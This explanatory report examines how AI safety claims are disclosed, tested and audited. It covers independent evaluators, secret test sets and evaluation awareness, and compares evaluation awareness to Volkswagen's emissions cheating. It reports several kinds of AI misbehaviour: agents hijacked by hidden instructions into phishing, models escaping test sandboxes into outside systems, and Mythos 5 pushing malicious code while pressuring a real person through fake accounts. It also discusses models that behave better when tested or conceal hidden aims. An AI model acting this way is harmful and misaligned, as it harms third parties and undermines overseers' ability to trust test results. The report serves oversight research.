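The NeurIPS proposal gives an invented example with three claims about one model. The first is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The second is that safety training raised its refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. The third, which the researchers offer only as background, is that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. The researchers disclose that nobody estimated how often the AI judges were wrong on the first claim. Given how often the judges in the joint exercise disagreed with people, a regulator should ask for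 that estimate before relying on the claim.

### The weightiest claims are the hardest to check

The same proposal argues that AI research has its standards of evidence backwards. For an ordinary claim about recognising images, researchers usually publish the code, the model and the test. For a claim that a model refuses harmful requests, they may publish only a percentage. When a developer reports that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it often publishes a few paragraphs without the test procedure. Governments rely most on a developer's overall conclusion that its model poses an acceptable risk, yet that conclusion may have no traceable method.

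As evidence, the paper cites a 2025 index that gave AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. It also discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because key passages were redacted and much of the testing relied on internal methods.

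The pattern is plausible, but the paper did not test it by trying to reproduce a sample of claims at each level. There is also a legitimate reason for part of it, since the tests behind the most important claims are often the most dangerous to publish. The paper acknowledges this and proposes three levels of disclosure, each with a limit on how strong a claim may be.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What others can check | What the claim can support |
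|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Anyone can rerun the test with the published prompts, code and scoring rules | Whatever the results would ordinarily support |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Approved reviewers see the materials, and the public sees a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
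| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The public sees the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never a decision to release a model |

The restricted level will sometimes be unfair to a developer that ran an excellent test in secret. But outsiders can't tell that developer from one that ran a poor test, so it seems right to give neither much credit.

Few people are qualified to do controlled review, and some of them have ties to the companies. The paper proposes limiting the panel to independent academics and government staff, excluding anyone who has worked with the researchers in the past five years, and starting with at most five papers per conference. A company could still avoid the rules by publishing on its own website. A regulator is in a stronger position than a conference because it can refuse to count evidence that nobody else may see.

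### When publishing a test is dangerous

Some researchers object that a full report on a dangerous-capability test would help the people the test is meant to stop. A question set on chemical weapons may contain correct answers, and attackers can copy prompts from a list of successful jailbreaks. Publication can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

The objection justifies keeping some materials secret, but not all of them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as government testers, and the public. The developer may need the exact jailbreak to fix it. The public needs only an account of how the testers wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with a few harmless examples.

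ISED recommends withholding a large share of a test's questions, because a developer could spoil the test by generating similar questions from the published ones. The hidden questions also provide a check, since a model that scores 90% on the public questions and 65% on hidden ones of the same difficulty has probably learned the public ones.

Governments have started to build sequestered tests, which keep the questions from developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US program, launched in July 2026, that tests models on hidden data from outside experts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale says it withheld the data so no model would have already seen the questions.

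Fewer people can notice mistakes in a secret test. The institutes found the wrong file name by reading logs of the agents' attempts, and a similar error could remain in a secret test for years. At least one other trusted team should inspect the questions and a sample of the logs.

Replication avoids much of the problem because the second team writes its own questions. That team needs to know the claim, the conditions and the scoring rules, but it doesn't need the first team's questions.

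### When a result expires

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system described in compliance documents may not be the one that customers use. The telephone company could therefore agree with the regulator in advance on which events require new tests.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model, filter, permission check, tools or memory | The new version, in full |
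| The provider changes its hardware or numerical precision, or monitoring detects an unexplained change | A short test first, then a full one if anything looks different |
| A new group of customers starts using the agent | Conversations typical of that group |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack, or a real disclosure occurs | That attack or failure, with variations |
| The test conversations leak | The same claim, with new conversations |
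| The claim's end date arrives | The current version, in full |

A short test might consist of 3,000 conversations. If the agent's disclosure rate had risen to ten times its limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations, this test would catch at least one disclosure about 95% of the time. It would miss an agent at twice the limit about 55% of the time, so it can reliably detect only large increases in the disclosure rate and can't renew the original claim.

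The company can't rely on its provider to announce every change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. The paper proposes a program that detects changes by regularly sending the model the same inputs and comparing the answers with earlier ones. It uses inputs for which even a tiny change to the model noticeably shifts the answers, much as rounding changed the choice between "know" and "have". This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

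An alarm means that the old result may no longer apply. The agent isn't necessarily less safe, since the change could be an improvement. The company could limit the agent to general questions until the short test is finished.

Tests also change. Terminal-Bench's latest version corrects some tasks and drops others that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the previous version. To find out whether a new agent is safer than the old one, the company has to run both on the same version of the test, which it can do only if the old agent still exists. The company should therefore ask its provider to keep each tested version of the agent available at least until a second team has finished checking it.

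## Who independently tests frontier models

Only a few government bodies and a handful of small private evaluators are available to independently test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most can test only what the developer agrees to show them, and what they may publish often depends on a contract with the company whose claims they are checking.

### What each tester can see

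Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government, but it can't force a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. These can give it extensive access. In 2025 OpenAI let it test versions of a model with some safeguards removed and read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in a computer-using agent. The company's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

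Some American arrangements give developers even more discretion. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 scheme in which developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for government scrutiny of models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary too.

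The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel a developer to provide access to a model. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies, or if it suspects an EU-wide risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can impose these fines only from August 2026, and it isn't required to evaluate every model.

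Private evaluators have no legal powers, but some now have more access than governments usually do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less generous terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

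METR's position used to be much weaker. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it did not want anyone to say it had "audited" either model.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims suit testing by attempted refutation unusually well; for example, a single log of a real attempt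 in internal use would refute the third.

The newsletter also complains that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

| Tester | Legal basis | Access | Time and staff | Can it publish without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Varies, and has included models with safeguards removed | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Depends on the agreement |
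| CAISI | Voluntary agreements, or none for models anyone can download | Early versions from some developers, and the full weights of downloadable models | – | Yes for downloadable models; otherwise it depends on the agreement |
| EU AI Office | Article 92 of the AI Act | Can demand access to the model and its source code | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets |
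| METR at Anthropic | Contract | Internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | Six staff | Yes, after narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Contract | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Six staff for four months | Yes, after redactions, but what employees say needs confirmation |

Small teams can still find new vulnerabilities. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several during three weeks of attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents.

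### What the law requires now

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and to document the results. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further by committing signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is similar to another whose safety it has already established, or if it has looked properly for an evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. With so few evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal. Meta declined to sign the code.

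California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose, with each new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer can lawfully report that they took no part, but a materially false disclosure could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits.

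The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

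According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed at a meeting on 3 December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January.

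Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. One company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a team to attack its safeguards for four months, and another by paying for a review of its paperwork. It will be easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor has checked anything difficult. The auditors' contracts would be more informative if they stated which claims the auditor will try to refute.

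Anthropic, one of the signatories, argued for more than this in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It said its own testing policy was insufficient because it relied on decisions by a single private company. Anthropic expected that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement for releasing AI models widely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

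Anthropic uses its own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research enough, dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

METR examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, in what METR described as a small number of cases.

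The main measurement used an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' scores on many tests. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if it were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

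METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

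| What Anthropic or its staff had said | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| Progress was 1.7 times as fast as before (technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model) | Revised to 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models |
| AI had not yet doubled the speed of research (August risk report) | The public report understated the acceleration |
| Staff were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model (informal polls) | Very weak evidence about the company as a whole |
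| AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own (interviews) | Reported as what staff had told METR |

The first correction is small, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

The second is harder to judge because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without that contribution would be about 1.18 instead of 1.9, so AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast. The real figure is probably higher, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, and METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling. METR's headline number therefore doesn't by itself refute Anthropic's August claim. METR's criticism of the risk report also drew on a private version of that report and other unpublished data, according to ETV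 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other reasons for caution are that the index belongs to the company under assessment and favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, METR thought it might have underestimated the acceleration if further automation of research was already adding to it.

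Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that remained inside the company. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise didn't change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the internal models by codename, the last of which finished training in September or October.

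METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state that they depended on hidden material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a report about a dangerous acceleration shouldn't add to it. But the redactions also protect the company's business, and readers can't tell which reason applies to which passage.

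### An American test of a Chinese model

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so CAISI ran the models on its own servers and needed nothing from the company.

In one test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI hid hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

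The evaluation also found that, on 13 performance tests, one American model reached a similar level to DeepSeek for 35% less on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost.

CAISI could not check all of DeepSeek's safety claims. In a scientific paper that same month, DeepSeek rated the original R1 as moderately safe on its own and much safer behind the filtering system the company runs around it. CAISI tested a later version without that system, so its result is strong evidence about what happens when a business downloads the model and adds no protection, but much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own service.

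CAISI was independent of DeepSeek but not neutral between the United States and China. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that American AI dominates. Readers don't have to take the result on trust, though, because any laboratory can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. METR had far more access at Anthropic, but almost nobody can check its assessment. Deep access and easy replication are both valuable to a regulator, but a single assessment currently rarely has both.

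### Four levels of assurance

Companies may describe all of these exercises as independent assessments, so readers need a way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and looks at more of the company.

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models escaped from a test environment this year. (Anthropic has reported four such escapes, in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into other organisations' systems.) The levels might work as follows.

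| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The model stayed contained in the auditor's tests, if the company described the set-up correctly |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation | The company's logs and procedures also support the claim |
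| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and covers all relevant systems and processes | No relevant system had an escape, unless the company went to some lengths to hide it |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The company did not hide an escape either |

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's work at Anthropic seems to come close to AAL-2 on one narrow question, but METR didn't review the whole company, and Anthropic researchers collected much of the data.

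The levels would be most useful to insurers, customers and officials who can't judge an audit for themselves. But the levels don't measure how hard the auditor looked for failures, and an auditor with excellent access could still run 50 easy tests. Brundage and colleagues treat rigour as a separate principle, so an audit report should give both the level and the details of the tests. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it.

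### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. Its supporters include UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from advising the EU AI Office. If METR and one of these bodies reach the same conclusion, their agreement may reflect shared methods.

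The first company that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator was Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. That seems right, because an auditor that could lose a large consulting contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest.

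An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company to invite it back. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power. The best evidence that METR can resist this pressure is that it has published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, it concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later, which is encouraging, but a system of oversight should not rely on one company's good behaviour.

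Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, contribute to a common fund from which a regulator pays auditors it chooses. This would address both payment and selection, but it would need a law, because a company that expected a bad result could otherwise refuse to contribute.

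Evaluators get information from employees as well as documents. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which may limit what evaluators can learn from them. Contracts could allow evaluators to interview employees privately, as METR has proposed.

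### How much secrecy is justified

Some secrecy is necessary because some test questions are dangerous and evaluators can leak what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

Hiding a result because it is embarrassing is much harder to defend. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, so a reader can give that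 report more weight than the one from November.

When the hidden evidence is essential, the best remedy is probably to give a second reader full access. UK AISI or CAISI could read METR's full 100 pages and report publicly whether the conclusions follow. Congress could also subpoena the report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested, but politicians might then leak the details Anthropic wanted to protect.

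### Researchers without a contract

Many possible testers have no agreement with any developer. A university group that tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the group's accounts or threaten to sue.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access under the code, or punish them for publishing. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Because the promise covers evaluators who are given access, it helps invited researchers more than uninvited ones.

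Independent testers have only partial legal protection in the United States. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but it isn't clear that this covers research on bias or harmful advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for such research.

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for testers who act in good faith and follow established practices, without excusing those who cause real damage. Until testers have this protection, a lack of published failures may be partly due to researchers' fear of the consequences. A regulator can ask the developer how many outsiders applied to test the model, how many it turned away, and whether it closed anyone's account for trying to test it.

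## Systems that behave differently when tested

An independent tester with generous access can still get a misleading result if the system behaves differently during the test. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that did this. The official emissions test ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

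### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road. The council expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team connected portable analysers to the exhausts and drove the cars on five kinds of route in California, including motorways, city streets and hills.

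The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on the hilly route, so the analysers or the roads could not easily explain the Volkswagen results.

These measurements showed that the cars had high emissions on the road but did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. The California regulator tested updated cars and found little improvement. It also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the speed schedule many times, and emissions rose during the run. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models. About 11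 million vehicles worldwide had the deceptive software.

Europe had been developing an on-road test since 2011, because its researchers had found large gaps between laboratory and road emissions. Since September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. The route varies, so software can't recognise the test by a fixed schedule of speeds. On this drive, diesels could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, and from 2020 new models could emit up to 1.43 times the limit.

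### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise the test. An AI model can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers "I think you're testing me", and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. A model can also suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts this unwritten suspicion at about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview.

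UK AISI found the highest figure when it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute published its findings on 2 December 2026, and *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes them in detail. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

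The figures of 13%, 29% and 96% count different things in different tests, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. Anthropic's own measurements allow a fairer comparison. cheema (2026) takes them from the company's technical report in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

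### What the 96% does and doesn't imply

For test results to mislead as Volkswagen's did, the model has to suspect a test, tell tests apart from real use, and behave better in tests. The 96% measures only the first. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of ordinary conversations, it would be poor at telling the two apart, and the 96% would matter much less. UK AISI's figure has no matching figure for real use.

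The figure also does not show that the model behaves worse in real use. A cautious person who wonders whether a strange email is a training exercise may still treat it as real. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and to act as if the consequences may be real. But cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of testing changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

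Some published numbers are indirectly relevant to the question. Anthropic put its models in deliberately weakened test environments and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside those environments.

| Model | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | Used something outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

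Opus 5.5 was about as test-aware as Mythos 5.1 but broke out far less often, which suggests that awareness alone doesn't explain the improvement. This evidence is weak because the two columns come from different tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

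Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a real person to approve it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test.

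The experiments suggest that this was not an honest mistake. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often attacked even in situations where it agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also never made the opposite mistake of arguing that simulated targets were real.

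Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to have believed it was in a simulation. That seems right, particularly because such beliefs can be wrong. Anthropic says that in the four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

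If a model can recognise that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, a pass is weaker evidence for a safety claim than it would otherwise be, but a failure still counts against the claim.

### Why a clean record may prove nothing

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, compares two hypothetical models. One has a hidden aim but conceals it whenever it is being tested, and the other has no such aim. Both produce the same test record, so a regulator can't tell from the record which model it has.

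The argument is valid, but it depends on how well the first model hides. If a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, and such a model would pass every test, the suspicion is still 10% after a million passes. If such a model instead fails to recognise 2% of tests and misbehaves in all of those, it would pass all of 100 independent tests only about 13% of the time, and a clean record would cut the regulator's suspicion to about 1.5%. Real tests are seldom independent, though, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others written in the same style. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for current models.

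The paper limits its argument to claims that something serious and hidden is absent, such as a secret aim or a tendency to deceive. It accepts that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims about bias, robustness or specific abilities. It calls a safety claim "fragile assurance" if either of two things is true:

- an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions;
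- the evidence is of a kind that can't support the conclusion.

A fragile claim may still be true. Volkswagen's cars show that a system can behave differently when tested even if its test results are reproducible, because any laboratory could have repeated the official test and got the same clean result.

The paper's other term is the "audit gap", the distance between the access that a law's evidence assumes and the access that independent testers can actually get. It ranks access on five levels:

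1. running the model and reading its answers;
2. reading the developer's documents as well;
3. seeing some of the model's internal activity;
4. full access to the model and its training data;
5. inspection by a state with legal powers.

The paper examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. In its seven main examples, testers never had enough access to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mostly covers claims that ordinary tests can check.

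The paper's idea is useful, but its scoring is unreliable. It gives California's SB 53 the worst grade, even though it codes the law as accepting test results and documents, which outside evaluators can already obtain. The grade reflects what it would take to verify the claims, which differs from the paper's definition of the gap. The paper also wrongly says that SB 53 has no civil penalties. It checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and it based its assessment of testers' access on agreements from 2024 and 2025, which predate METR's much deeper access to Anthropic.

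### A pilot using evidence from inside the model

Since behaviour alone can't settle claims about hidden properties, the paper proposes a voluntary six-part pilot that adds evidence from the model's internal activity.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the model reliably does something in a given context, which the verifier can check on cases kept from the developer |
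| Evidence | Three kinds of internal evidence, alongside the usual refusal rates |
| Thresholds | Minimum results, fixed in advance by the verifier or another independent body |
| Reproduction | The verifier repeats the work in a sealed computing environment, without seeing the model's weights |
| Budget | A fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single H100 chip |
| Publication | A public report, whether or not the verifier reproduced the results |

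One example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help people make biological weapons. The first kind of evidence is a probe, a simple program trained to detect a concept from the numbers inside a model as it runs. Here the probe must recognise requests for such help with a score of at least 0.95, which means it ranks a random dangerous request above a random harmless one at least 95% of the time.

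The second kind is an experiment that disables the components behind refusals, after which refusals must drop by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the mechanism. The paper calls for all three because any one could mislead, and a developer would find it harder to game them together.

The fixed budget prevents the developer from running up endless costs for the verifier and the verifier from searching until something looks wrong. Requiring publication ensures that failed attempts are reported.

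The first kind of evidence and smaller versions of the second are feasible today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Producing the full set in sealed environments is still very expensive for models with 405 billion parameters or more, and frontier developers may be reluctant to share the version of a model from before safety training.

A larger problem is that the pilot doesn't test the claims that motivated it. A verifier can check case by case whether a model refuses particular requests, but not whether it has a hidden aim, and the pilot's rules exclude claims that nobody can check in this way. A successful pilot would be valuable because it would show that a particular safeguard works as the developer says, but it wouldn't show whether the model has a hidden aim.

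The paper's evidence on hidden aims is somewhat better. It comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with tools for reading the model's internal activity did substantially better than a team without access to the model's data. Like a test with a planted fault, the experiment shows that a method can find a known problem. It is weaker evidence that the method would find an aim that arose by accident, because nobody could then tell the searchers that there was something to find.

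According to the paper, its position would change if ordinary tests routinely caught hidden aims before release over the next two or three years, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed tests at identifying models that only appear well behaved.

### Secret and realistic tests

The simplest remedy is to keep the questions secret, as the US testing programme launched in July 2026 does. The road map from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) invites outsiders to contribute an unpublished dataset or submit a model. The organisers plan to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

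The programme is small so far, having started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, all three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, and the programme measures performance more than safety.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. If American regulators had kept their schedule of speeds secret, Volkswagen's software would have had one fewer clue that a car was being tested, but it could still have detected that the car was driving for miles without the steering wheel turning.

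Testers can also make tests more like real use. Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's remarks an urgent sign that it needed to do this. In November 2026 it published Siren, a set of more than 1,700 tests. Each gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened test environment, with something useful left just outside. A model that breaks out enters a second closed environment, so it can't harm anyone.

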